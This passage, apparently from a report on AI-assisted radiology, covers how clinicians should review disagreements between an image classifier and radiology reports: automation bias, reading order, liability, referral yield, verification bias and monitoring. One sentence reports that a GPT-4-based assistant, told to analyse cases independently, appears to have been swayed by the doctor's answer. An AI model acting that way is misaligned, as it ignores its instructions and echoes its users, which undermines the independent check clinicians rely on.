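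At a conference in late 2026, Bahl and colleagues presented a version in which a radiologist reads every mammogram and the AI labels its own prediction as reliably positive, reliably negative or uncertain. In uncertain cases, it suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgment. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 95% with this system, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without AI, although the article's summary gives 93% for the new system. Specificity did not differ significantly.

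The test cases must have included a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening does. When the radiologists worked without AI, only 66.4% of their negative readings were correct, so about a third of the women they cleared had cancer. In the Dutch data, fewer than one examination in 100 involved a cancer, so calling every mammogram negative would have been correct more than 99% of the time. Bahl said the system still needs larger reader studies and tests in more varied screening populations.

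## Arranging the clinician's review

A referral is worthwhile only if the review is better than an ordinary second look at the same radiograph. That depends partly on who does the review, what they see and in what order they see it. The hospital should decide these things in advance, because the cases will arrive in the middle of someone's shift.

### The report's author or someone else

The radiologist who wrote the report is the obvious person to ask, especially about its wording. She knows the patient's history, can tell at once whether "left" should have been "right", and can correct the report herself.

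If the question is about the image, the radiologist who wrote the report has already answered it once. Suppose that nine patients on the invented ward have a high image score and a pneumothorax that the report's author missed. An author who repeats 60% of her misses would find about four of them on a second look. A colleague who misses a quarter of pneumothoraces, like the ward's radiologists in general, would find about seven. The colleague's true number is probably lower, because a pneumothorax that one radiologist has missed is likely to be harder to see than most. The 60% is only a guess, but a hospital could measure the real figure by sending the same cases to both the author and a colleague.

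When a second reader disagrees with the report's author, many reading programmes use arbitration, in which another reader decides. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* tested arbitration between an AI reader and a human reader of eye photographs. This arrangement substantially reduced human reading, with comparable accuracy in some settings. The researchers recommend it mainly for research cohorts and clinical trials, where nobody is waiting for treatment. On a ward, a phone call between the two radiologists is probably quicker, and either should be able to send the doctor without waiting for the other to agree.

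Reviewers may also find a colleague harder to contradict than a machine. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, after a wrong first reading, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first reader was AI as when it was a person. Overall accuracy was still lower with AI as the first reader (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms. Possible deference to colleagues is a reason to withhold the signed report, or at least its author's name, until the reviewer has looked at the image.

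### How radiologists use an AI's probability

A reviewer who sees the image score has to combine it with her own reading. This is the pooling problem again, but without a formula. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how well radiologists do this.

The experiment included 227 radiologists, most of them recruited through companies that read images remotely for US hospitals, and used the records of 324 past patients. The radiologists read chest radiographs under four conditions: the image alone, the image with a classifier's probabilities, the image with the clinical history, and all three together. For each finding, they gave a probability and, unless they had definitely ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The reference answer was the average opinion of five chest specialists, so "accuracy"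 means agreement with experts, not with CT or later outcomes. The main analysis covered two broad findings, abnormal white areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart or central chest, but not pneumothorax.

The classifier was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Their estimates moved 18.3% closer to its predictions in response, but on average they became no more accurate. The clinical history, in contrast, reduced the average gap between their estimates and the reference by 4%. The classifier's average effect was close to zero because it made radiologists more accurate when it predicted with high confidence that a finding was absent, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

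To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the estimates that radiologists gave for the same patient with and without the AI:

log-odds with AI = b × log of the AI's likelihood ratio + d × log-odds without AI

For someone who combined the evidence perfectly, b and d would both be 1, and the likelihood ratio would count only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The best-fitting version had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and it calculated the likelihood ratio as if the two readings were independent. The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight and ignored that both readings came from the same image.

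Giving a signal less weight roughly corrects for double counting, but these mistakes don't always cancel out, because ignoring the overlap can also move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a suspicious line and puts the probability of a pneumothorax at 0.60, in a group where the prior is 0.10. The classifier then gives 0.30. Treated as independent evidence, that score supports a pneumothorax because it is above the prior, and with the fitted weights her estimate would rise to 0.67. But if the classifier usually gives much higher scores to lines that turn out to be real, a score of 0.30 is a reason for doubt. In the experiment, this effect appeared when the AI's prediction was between 0.2 and 0.6. Radiologists who saw the prediction gave higher probabilities on average, although the correct combination would have lowered them.

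Underweighting matters more in the running case. If a reviewer started from the report score of 0.03, saw the image score of 0.80 and weighted both like the average radiologist in this study, she would arrive at about 0.11, compared with 0.53 from Bayes' rule. She would leave the patient on routine observation, so the referral would not change the patient's care. The weights come from other findings and may not apply to pneumothorax, but a designer shouldn't assume that a clinician who sees both numbers will combine them well.

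Agarwal and colleagues first released the paper in July 2023 and revised it in November 2025. The figures above are from the August 2026 version. They had not preregistered the method for choosing between models. Results also varied widely around the averages, and 48% of the radiologists did better with AI than without it. They conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI, unless training can correct the mistakes. The 324 patients appear to be the ones Sun, Strong and Noble used to test deferral with guidance. If so, the CheXpert classifier, which shares its name with a text model, read the images in that test.

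The simplest remedy for the ward is to ask the reviewer for her own probability before she sees the image score, then combine the two with the pooling formula. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people may answer strategically under such arrangements. For example, a reviewer who thinks the formula gives her opinion too little weight may enter 0.99 when she believes 0.80. The hospital can detect this by checking the calibration of reviewers' probabilities, as it does for the classifier.

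### Reading the image before seeing the AI

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures for the most experienced group were 82.3% and 45.5%.

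Newer studies of pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, found much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), wrong AI advice led pathologists to reverse a correct first assessment at a rate of about 7%. Under time pressure, they relied more on the advice, but these reversals did not become more frequent. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI, four weeks apart. With AI, they gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model 93 times. In 81 of these, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI could have misled them in at most 12.

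The experiments differ too much to give a single rate of automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues deliberately built up trust and then made three in ten suggestions wrong, which is closer to a stress test than to normal use. Reviewers on the invented ward would instead see mostly false alarms, because in the table with shared errors only 190 of the 1,018 patients with a positive classifier result and a negative report have a pneumothorax. A reviewer who sees more than four false alarms for every real case may start to dismiss the classifier without looking properly.

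Reading the image first should protect against both habits, but there is little evidence that it does. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, participants interpreted radiographs, saw the AI's output and could then change their answers. Accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, or by 9.6 points among students. So a wrong suggestion can still lower accuracy after readers have committed to an answer. The study compared answers before and after the feedback, so it doesn't show how these readers would have done if they had seen the AI's output from the start.

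Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, tested the order directly by randomly assigning 70 doctors to consult a customised version of GPT-4 either before or after forming their own opinion. The average score was 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. The AI alone scored at least as well as either group did with its help, so doctors who had already committed to an answer may have kept it when they should have switched.

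This is the best argument against reading first, though it comes from written cases without images. A reviewer can directly check the AI's claim about an area of a radiograph, which is harder to do with a list of possible diagnoses.

Everett and colleagues also found signs that the doctor's answer influenced the AI. They had told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that it didn't always do so. If a language model serves as an extra reader on the ward, the system should not show it the reviewer's opinion until it has answered.

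On balance, it makes sense for the reviewer on the ward to read the case before seeing what the classifier and the report found. She would start with the radiograph, any earlier images and the clinical history, and enter a probability. The system would then show her the area the classifier marked and the sentence from the report, and she would enter a second probability. The second step is needed because a faint line at the edge of the lung is easier to find once it has been pointed out. Even if the first step doesn't make her more accurate, it produces an independent reading that the hospital can pool with the other signals and use to measure shared errors.

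A reviewer who receives only cases where the classifier and the report disagree knows that something is in dispute, so the first reading won't be completely blind. Mixing in some cases where they agree would help.

### Showing the two scores separately

Storing both the image score and the report score is clearly useful, but it is less clear whether the reviewer should see both, because people may use them badly. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment on used cars. The 240 participants had bought or evaluated used cars before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser, and no clinicians took part.

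Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. The AI model GPT-5.1 gave advice based on the whole listing. Half the participants also saw two separate assessments by the model, one from the photographs and one from the specifications. Some participants in each half also received written explanations.

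The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time, whether the separate assessments agreed or disagreed. Because agreement didn't indicate whether the advice was correct, the experiment isolated how people react to agreement itself.

| Listings | What participants did | Overall advice only | Separate assessments too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments agreed | Followed correct advice | 70.8% | 80.0% |
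| Assessments agreed | Overrode wrong advice | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagreed | Followed correct advice | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagreed | Overrode wrong advice | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When the assessments agreed, participants who could see them followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the assessments disagreed, seeing them changed almost nothing. Showing the separate assessments raised overall accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Explanations raised it by a statistically significant 2.9 points, mainly because participants accepted correct advice more often, not because they spotted more errors. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 61.8% to 66.9%, below the AI's 75%, so each group would have done better on average by always following the AI.

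Mishra and colleagues make three suggestions for designers:

- show the separate assessments only when they conflict
- tell people what a conflict means for the system's reliability
- explain the conflict itself instead of giving each side's case separately

The researchers have not tested any of these, and they cite an experiment in which adding explanations for each model to a plain warning of disagreement could increase overreliance. They also note several limits. Participants never learned whether they had been right, so they couldn't find out how informative a disagreement was. The photograph assessments tended to favour a reasonable price, which may have made conflicts look unimportant. The researchers also didn't record whether people looked at the separate assessments.

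On the ward, agreement is informative because a pneumothorax is far more likely after two positive results than after two negative ones. A clinician is therefore partly right to find agreement reassuring, but she will be too reassured if she treats the two signals as independent. Referral already largely follows the first suggestion, because most cases that reach a reviewer are conflicts.

The second suggestion is easy to adopt and probably the most useful. Below the two scores, the screen could show how often similar patients had a pneumothorax: "Of 100 patients here with a positive classifier result and a negative report, about 19 had a pneumothorax." If there are enough past cases, the figure could be specific to scores near 0.80, where about half of the patients would have one. The reviewer could then judge how seriously to take the conflict, which they can't do from "0.80" and "0.03"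 alone.

For the third, the screen could show a direct question about the area the classifier marked, such as whether the line at the top of the left lung is the edge of a collapsed lung or a skin fold. The reviewer can answer that from the image, whereas a general explanation of how the classifier works would give her nothing to check.

### What to write down

Besides whether the reviewer agreed with the AI, the hospital needs to record the eventual diagnosis and the reviewer's reading from before she saw the AI's output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) reports that radiologists in routine practice agreed with 84.1% of an AI's positive results for clots in the lung and 97.2% of its negative ones. You can't tell from these rates whether the radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes or overruled it when it was right. The hospital needs the eventual diagnosis to tell that, and the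 earlier reading to tell whether the AI influenced the reviewer. The pathology study could separate its 12 changed diagnoses from the other 81 only because it had both the eventual diagnoses and the earlier readings.

The reviewer should also give a reason when she changes her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms with AI and explained each change. When they changed a rating, they were about equally likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment, or that they had another reason. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A menu with these options takes a few seconds to complete. If most of the answers are "trusted the AI", the reviews are adding little independent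 evidence.

For each referral, the system should store both scores, the software versions, the reviewer's two probabilities, her reason for any change between them, the action taken and the time of each step. It can add the diagnosis later. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. A flag that a radiologist overruled may therefore remain visible for years, so it is better to keep her reason with it.

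### When no reviewer is free

A referral rule needs a time limit for the review and an action to take if the limit passes. Otherwise a patient in the queue stays on routine observation, which amounts to following the report without anyone having decided to.

The illustrative losses from the previous section can be used to limit how long a patient waits for review. Suppose the loss from delay used there, 10 for a patient with a pneumothorax, applies to each hour of waiting. At a pooled probability of 0.53, review then has a lower expected loss than sending the doctor immediately only if it comes within about 50 minutes. At 0.11, review is better than routine observation alone even after a wait of almost seven hours. A single limit for the whole queue would be too long for the first patient or needlessly short for the second.

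If the expected wait exceeds the limit, the system should act at once rather than wait for the limit to pass. For the patient at 0.53, that means sending the doctor, who will examine her before doing anything invasive, so a person still makes the final decision. Falling back on routine observation is riskier because it could be hours before anyone looks at the patient again. A system that does so should at least tell the ward staff that the classifier and the report disagree and that no radiologist has resolved the disagreement.

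### Who answers for the decision

Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when an AI system contributes to harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

The way a hospital arranges the reading may affect how a jury sees the radiologist. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims* (*Nature Health*, March 2026). According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), 282 adults read about a patient with a suspected stroke. An AI system correctly flagged the CT scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which made the bleeding worse and caused permanent brain damage.

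When the radiologist in the scenario read the scan once, with the AI's flag in view, 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient, in effect finding that the radiologist had breached the duty of care. When the radiologist read the scan first without AI and then again with the flag, reaching the same conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (53%) sided with the patient. That was close to the rate in scenarios where the radiologist used no AI.

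The missed bleed and the injury were the same in both versions, so the participants were responding to the procedure. They may have seen the double reading as evidence of careful judgment. But they read a short description online rather than sitting through a trial, and the study doesn't show what would happen if the AI had missed the bleed too. It also didn't measure whether reading twice makes radiologists more accurate. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports that the researchers presume it does and accept that it may take longer. If a hospital adopted double reading only for legal protection, reviewers could end up clicking through the second step, which wouldn't help patients.

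Under English law, negligence depends on whether the clinician acted reasonably. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that doctors are generally not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, provided the practice has a logical basis. She argues that declining to follow an AI isn't automatically negligent, even when the AI is more accurate than the average doctor. A duty to use or follow the AI would also require the institution to endorse it and the doctor to have enough information to judge its output.

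If a reviewer departs from an established protocol without explanation, a court may infer a breach. If the ward's protocol is to send a doctor at a pooled probability of 0.20 or higher and the reviewer decides against it at 0.53, she should write down why. The hospital also has reason to keep good records, because only it is likely to have the scores and the times. Berz argues that courts may draw conclusions against a party that failed to preserve or disclose information under its control.

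In the European Union, the AI Act classes AI medical devices as high-risk if they need assessment by an outside body, which covers most diagnostic image software. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. A reviewer who sees only a pooled probability and has 30 seconds to confirm it could hardly do any of this. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

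In the United States, the FDA regulates the classifier as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software from this regulation, but not software that analyses medical images. Agarwal and colleagues note that the tools the FDA has approved for clinical decisions typically support a clinician instead of acting alone. Clearance applies to a product's stated use, so a classifier cleared to assist a radiologist isn't cleared for use in a pooling formula that can override her report. A hospital or developer that plans to let the combined system act without review should ask the FDA about that use before building it.

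## Measuring whether referral works

The usual measure of whether referral works is the *referral yield*, the share of referred cases in which review finds an error that matters. Published yields range from under 1% to 68%, mostly because hospitals choose the cases in very different ways. Even a high yield doesn't show how many errors never reached a reviewer or whether patients did better.

### Four programmes and their yields

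Four studies checked signed reports in the background, with a radiologist reviewing cases that the classifier marked positive and the text model marked negative.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes one health system's check of urgent CT scans for bleeding in the head, broken neck bones and clots in the lungs. *Clinical Implementation of a Combined Artificial Intelligence and Natural Language Processing Quality Assurance Program* (Cavallo, de Santo and colleagues, 2023) describes a check for lung nodules on CT scans from an emergency department. The Dutch system that Topff and colleagues evaluated covered seven kinds of finding on chest radiographs. A practice that reads scans remotely for several sites looked for liver lesions on CT scans ordered to examine the lung arteries. The first two programmes corrected reports for current patients, and the other two tested the method on past cases.

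| Programme | Screened | Referred | Confirmed | Referral yield | Confirmed per 10,000 screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent CT, three findings | 111,674 | 46 | 26 missed diagnoses | 57% | 2.3 |
| Lung nodules on CT | 19,246 | 50 | 34 amended reports | 68% | 17.7 |
| Liver lesions on CT | 2,573 | 136 | 13 missed lesions | 9.6% | 50.5 |
| Chest radiographs, seven findings | 25,104 | 5,289 | 35 relevant missed findings | 0.7% | 13.9 |

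The programmes rank differently in the last two columns. The urgent CT programme had a yield of 57% but found the fewest errors per 10,000 examinations. The chest radiograph system found six times as many, though its yield was by far the lowest. The programmes looked for different things, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a high yield can simply mean that a hospital refers very few cases.

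The urgent CT programme sent only 46 of the 12,412 scans that the AI marked as positive to review. A scan qualified only if the AI gave a high probability, the report was negative and nobody had opened the AI's output. The last condition excluded many false alarms that a radiologist had already considered and dismissed. It also excluded every case in which a radiologist looked at a correct flag and wrongly dismissed it, so the count of 26 missed diagnoses covers only scans for which nobody had opened the AI's output.

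Cavallo and colleagues checked only for lung nodules, using a classifier trained on nodules 6 to 30 mm across. Most of the missed nodules were on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, which show only part of the lungs. The radiologists reading those scans were presumably concentrating on other organs, like the radiologists who missed emboli on heart scans.

Checking more findings creates more false alarms. In the Dutch study, the software flagged 3,869 possible nodules or masses, and the radiologists confirmed 25 (0.6%). For pneumothorax, they confirmed six of 169 flags (3.6%), so a programme limited to pneumothorax would have had a yield about five times as high. Vague reports also added to the queue. In a random sample of 529 flagged cases, 94 reports used phrases such as "known extensive disease", which don't name the individual findings the classifier detects.

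The yield of referral also depends on the score threshold. On the invented ward, about 19% of patients with a positive classifier result and a negative report have a pneumothorax, compared with about half of those whose image score is near 0.80. Referring only patients with high scores would find a pneumothorax in a larger share of referrals but leave more pneumothoraces unreviewed.

The programmes also differed in what they counted as confirmed. Of the 34 patients with amended nodule reports, 20 received instructions to have new follow-up imaging. If only errors that change follow-up count, that programme's yield falls from 68% to 40%. Topff and colleagues used a stricter test, in which a radiologist employed by the vendor selected 47 relevant findings and the hospitals' own radiologists accepted 35.

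A much larger review shows how a yield can be overstated. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports on 93,326 chest radiographs requested by English general practices. The AI and the report disagreed on 28,261. According to the abstract, 6,750 of these had actionable findings, but that figure includes 1,756 cases that nobody reviewed. The categories of actionable findings in the results add up to 4,994 cases, or 18.8% of the 26,505 reviewed. This percentage isn't a referral yield either, because the report may already have mentioned the actionable finding and differed from the AI about something else. The researchers knew of only a few definite errors by the original readers.

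### When a low yield is good enough

The reviewer in the Dutch study spent about three seconds per case, because most false alarms were obvious at a glance. All 5,289 reviews took less than five hours, or under nine minutes per confirmed finding.

The ward's illustrative losses are 100 for a miss and 2 for a three-minute review. With these losses, review lowers the expected loss when its yield is above roughly 2%, assuming the reviewer is always right and the patient would otherwise stay on routine observation. A three-second review would carry a loss of about 0.03, which lowers the threshold to about 0.03%. The lowest yield in the table is 20 times that threshold.

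But the added workload is small only if reviewers can dismiss false alarms that quickly without also dismissing real findings. Nobody checked the 5,242 cases that the vendor's radiologist rejected, and that radiologist had no access to earlier images. A second reader could have checked a few hundred of them in less than an hour.

### Checking both directions

All four programmes looked only for findings that the report had missed. Kundisch, Hönning and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies*, looked for disagreements in both directions. They ran a commercial classifier on 4,946 emergency head CT scans from 18 German hospitals and compared its results with the original reports. A radiologist classified the reports by hand, which avoided false disagreements caused by a text model misreading them. A specialist who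 did not know either result then judged the 162 scans on which the two differed.

| Specialist's judgment | Only the AI reported a bleed | Only the radiologist reported a bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Bleed present | 29 | 33 |
| No bleed | 88 | 10 |

The other two scans were inconclusive. Of the 62 confirmed bleeds, 33 appeared only in the report and 29 only in the AI's output. If the hospitals had checked only scans with negative reports, they would have counted the 29 bleeds that radiologists missed but not the 33 that the AI missed. ITN Online reported a similar split among 40 unexpected lung clots at a Dallas hospital, where seven appeared only in the reports and four only in the AI's output.

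Cases where only the report was positive were also worth reviewing for the patients' sake. The report was wrong in 10 of these 43 cases (23%), close to the rate in cases where only the AI was positive (29 of 117, or 25%). A missed bleed can leave a patient on blood thinners, and a falsely reported one can lead to unnecessary monitoring.

Finding a missed bleed doesn't always change treatment. Clinicians judged that an earlier diagnosis would have affected the care of 16 of the 29 patients. More than seven months had passed by the time of the study, and the clinicians called only one patient back for another scan.

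### Verification bias

None of these programmes reviewed cases in which the classifier and the report agreed, so their counts leave out findings that both missed. This is *verification bias*, the error that results when a test's result influences who gets a reliable diagnosis.

If the ward in the invented table of 10,000 patients with shared errors reviewed every disagreement perfectly and assumed every agreement was correct, it would calculate a sensitivity of 81% for the reports and 96% for the classifier. The true figures are 75% and 90%. The ward would count the 60 patients whose pneumothorax both missed as healthy, and the 72 shared false alarms as correctly detected pneumothoraces.

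Kundisch and colleagues faced the same problem. They estimate that the reports missed 10.9% of bleeds and the AI missed 12.4%, but both figures are shares of the 267 bleeds that at least one of the two found. They acknowledge that their design cannot measure accuracy. They still regard the estimates as close, because they consider the chance of an error when the report and the AI agree "vanishingly small".

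We can test that with a simple formula. If the two signals' misses are independent, then:

missed by both = found only by the AI × found only in the report / found by both

For the head scans, this gives 29 × 33 / 205, or about five bleeds. That is not negligible beside the 29 that only the radiologists missed, though it is a tiny fraction of the 4,579 scans that both called negative. The estimate is probably too low, because classifiers and radiologists tend to miss the same cases. On the invented ward, shared misses are 5.6 times what the formula gives. The same ratio here would mean 26 bleeds that neither found, and would lower the reports' sensitivity from 89% to 81%.

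Woznitza and colleagues could count shared misses directly because they followed patients until June 2025. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 people. The AI result and the report had both been abnormal for 450 of them, only the AI result for 53, and only the report for 22. Both had been normal for the remaining 33, whereas the formula would have predicted about three such cases.

Leaving out those 33 patients would raise the apparent share of people with cancer whose reports were abnormal from 84.6% to 89.9%. Some of the 33 cancers may have been too small to see at the time, since half took at least 177 days to diagnose, compared with 38 days when both readings were abnormal. Radiologists could also see the AI's output, which may have made the two readings agree more often. But "abnormal" included any finding, so some of the 450 cancers may have been missed on radiographs flagged for another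 reason.

Statisticians have long warned against reviewing only disagreements. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that the practice is typically not recommended because it produces biased estimates. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, which calls the practice discrepant resolution, gives special attention to its problems.

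Checking only negative reports adds another distortion. *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased* (Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues, 2010) analyses screening trials in which patients have the second test only if the first is negative. The second test's measured accuracy then applies only to those patients. On the invented ward with shared errors, the classifier finds 90% of all pneumothoraces but only 76% of those that the report missed. The 76% is the relevant figure for a safety check, so a hospital that relied on the vendor's overall sensitivity would expect the classifier to catch more missed cases than it does.

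### Reviewing a sample of agreeing cases

A hospital can't give every patient a CT scan to look for shared misses, but it can check a random sample. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates the correction with a simple example in which 500 people have a screening scan and 100 of the scans are abnormal. Of the 100 people with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, and 50 of them have cancer. Of the 400 people with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, and five of them have cancer.

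Among people who had a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. But if five in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, we should expect 50 cancers among all 400 people with normal scans. The same calculation gives about 67 among the 100 people with abnormal scans, so the corrected sensitivity is 67/117, or 57%. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* attributes this method to Begg and Greenes and extends it to several tests.

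The correction assumes that the people checked are like those not checked, which is doubtful if doctors chose whom to check because something seemed wrong. Choosing the sample at random solves this. The correction is also imprecise when the sample contains few misses, because each cancer found after a normal scan stands for ten in the full group. Finding one more would lower the corrected sensitivity to 53%, and finding one fewer would raise it to 63%, so the sample has to be large enough to contain a reasonable number of misses.

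For a rare error, the usual formula for the sample size is:

number of cases = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

Here *p* is the expected error rate among agreeing cases, and the margin is how far the estimate may be from the true rate, with 95% confidence. On the invented ward with shared errors, 8,052 patients have two negative results and 60 of them have a pneumothorax, a rate of about 0.75%. The ward would need to check about 1,150 of the 8,052 patients to measure this rate to within half a percentage point. Halving the margin would require checking four times as many patients.

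Suppose the ward checks 1,150 of the 8,052 patients with two negative results and finds nine pneumothoraces. That suggests about 63 shared misses among all 8,052, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 29 to 120. The ward should also check some of the 782 patients with two positive results. About 130 would be enough to estimate the share of false alarms to within five percentage points, because that share is much higher than the share of misses among the negatives. If 12 of the 130 did not have a pneumothorax, we would estimate that about 710 of the 782 did.

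The ward can now correct its estimate of the reports' sensitivity. The reports identified 750 (710 + 40) of the 1,003 (710 + 190 + 40 + 63) pneumothoraces, or 75%. Allowing only for uncertainty about shared misses, the range is 71% to 77%, below the 81% that the ward calculated from disagreements.

A small sample with no errors can be falsely reassuring, because the true error rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size. If the ward checked 400 patients with two negative results and found no errors, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, which would mean 60 shared misses among the 8,052.

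At three minutes each, 1,150 reviews would take nearly 58 hours, about as long as reviewing every disagreement. The ward could spread them over a year or share the work with other hospitals. The cases reviewed could also serve as the agreeing cases that the ward mixes into its review queue.

Another reading of the same radiograph isn't enough, because the reviewer may miss the same small pneumothorax that everyone else missed. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones exaggerates both sensitivity and specificity. If a CT scan isn't justified, the ward can look for a later radiograph, a chest drain or a return to hospital. Follow-up will miss some small pneumothoraces that heal unnoticed, but it should find most of those that caused trouble.

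Zia, Fletcher and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software*, used both approaches at a Melbourne trauma centre. From a set of 2,916 head CT scans, they first ran an AI on those with negative reports. It flagged 20, and a specialist found four unreported bleeds that weren't an expected result of surgery. In a later period, a specialist reread all 1,446 scans, including those on which the AI and the report agreed, and found 30 bleeds that the AI had missed, a type of error the first check could not have found.

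### What to monitor

The *referral rate* is the easiest figure to track, but it fluctuates by chance. If the invented ward has 100 patients a week and the two signals disagree on 11.7% of them, there will be about 12 disagreements in an average week, and anything from 6 to 18 could easily occur by chance. Over four weeks the expected number is 47, so 60 or more would be a reason to look for a cause, such as a new report template or a software update.

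A falling referral rate may mean that radiologists are making fewer mistakes, or that they have started to agree with the AI without checking it. The sample of agreeing cases can distinguish the two, because shared errors would rise if radiologists had stopped checking.

In a programme that refers only cases where the AI output was unopened, the referral rate also depends on how often radiologists open the output. Of the 26 Melbourne radiologists who answered a survey, three used the AI all the time and nine never did. A hospital where use varies this much should record it alongside the referral rate.

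The hospital should calculate the *yield* separately for each direction of disagreement and each finding, because the overall yield can hide large differences. In the Dutch figures, the overall yield was 0.7%, but the yield for pneumothorax was 3.6%. The hospital should also define which errors matter before it starts counting them, so that the yield can't rise merely because reviewers start amending reports for trivial findings.

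*Reviewer reversals* are cases in which a later reader or diagnosis overturns the reviewer's decision. In the Dutch study, the hospitals' radiologists overturned 12 of the first reviewer's 47 positive decisions. In seven cases they did not think the finding was definitely present, in three they already knew about it from earlier images, and in two they considered it unimportant. Giving the first reviewer the earlier images would probably have prevented the three reversals of already known findings.

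Reversals of negative decisions are harder to find and more important. In the English study, 378 cancers were diagnosed after a reviewer had examined a disagreement about the patient's radiograph. In 57 of these cases, the reviewer had found nothing that needed action. Not all of those 57 cancers would have been visible, but a hospital can retrieve the images for each such case and decide whether the reviewer could have seen the cancer.

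The hospital should measure *delay* from the signing of the original report until someone acts on the correction. Cavallo and colleagues found a median of 11 hours to an amended report, which is fine for a lung nodule. In the urgent CT programme, staff documented the correction and told the clinicians within 24 hours in 85% of cases. A pneumothorax or a bleed among the other 15% would need investigating, so the hospital should track the slowest cases as well as the median.

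The evaluation should also split delay by time of day. Of the 29 bleeds that only the AI found in the German study, 25 came from scans read at night or on weekends, so a review team working only office hours would get to most of these patients late. The figure doesn't prove that radiologists miss more at night, because nights and weekends make up nearly three-quarters of the week and the study doesn't give the number of scans read in each period.

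*Drift* is a gradual or sudden change in the images, the patients or the way the hospital works that makes the system less accurate. Lundström and Lindvall (2022) give the example of a software update on a CT scanner in *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*. Hospitals can compare each month's images or scores with earlier ones, but a change in the images may not affect accuracy, and accuracy can fall while the scores look the same. The most direct test is to measure calibration, sensitivity and specificity again on recent patients with known diagnoses, some of whom can come from the random sample.

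Lundström and Lindvall also recommend logging every case in which a clinician overrules the AI. A change in the logged cases may be a sign of drift, but it may also mean that one radiologist needs training or that the department disagrees about what to report.

Finally, the ward should monitor *differences between patient groups*. In Melbourne, the AI detected 90% of bleeds in inpatients, 82% in emergency patients and 54% in outpatients. Only 13 outpatients had a bleed, so the confidence interval for the outpatient figure runs from 25% to 81%. The ward should compare results by patient position during the X-ray (lying down or standing up), age, sex, ethnicity and type of machine. Many of these groups will be too small for a firm conclusion within a year, but a large gap in one group's results is still a reason to check more of its cases.

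### What a trial would have to measure

Monitoring can show that reviews find errors, but researchers need to compare referral with ordinary practice to show that patients benefit. Recent randomised trials show that finding errors and benefiting patients can be very different outcomes.

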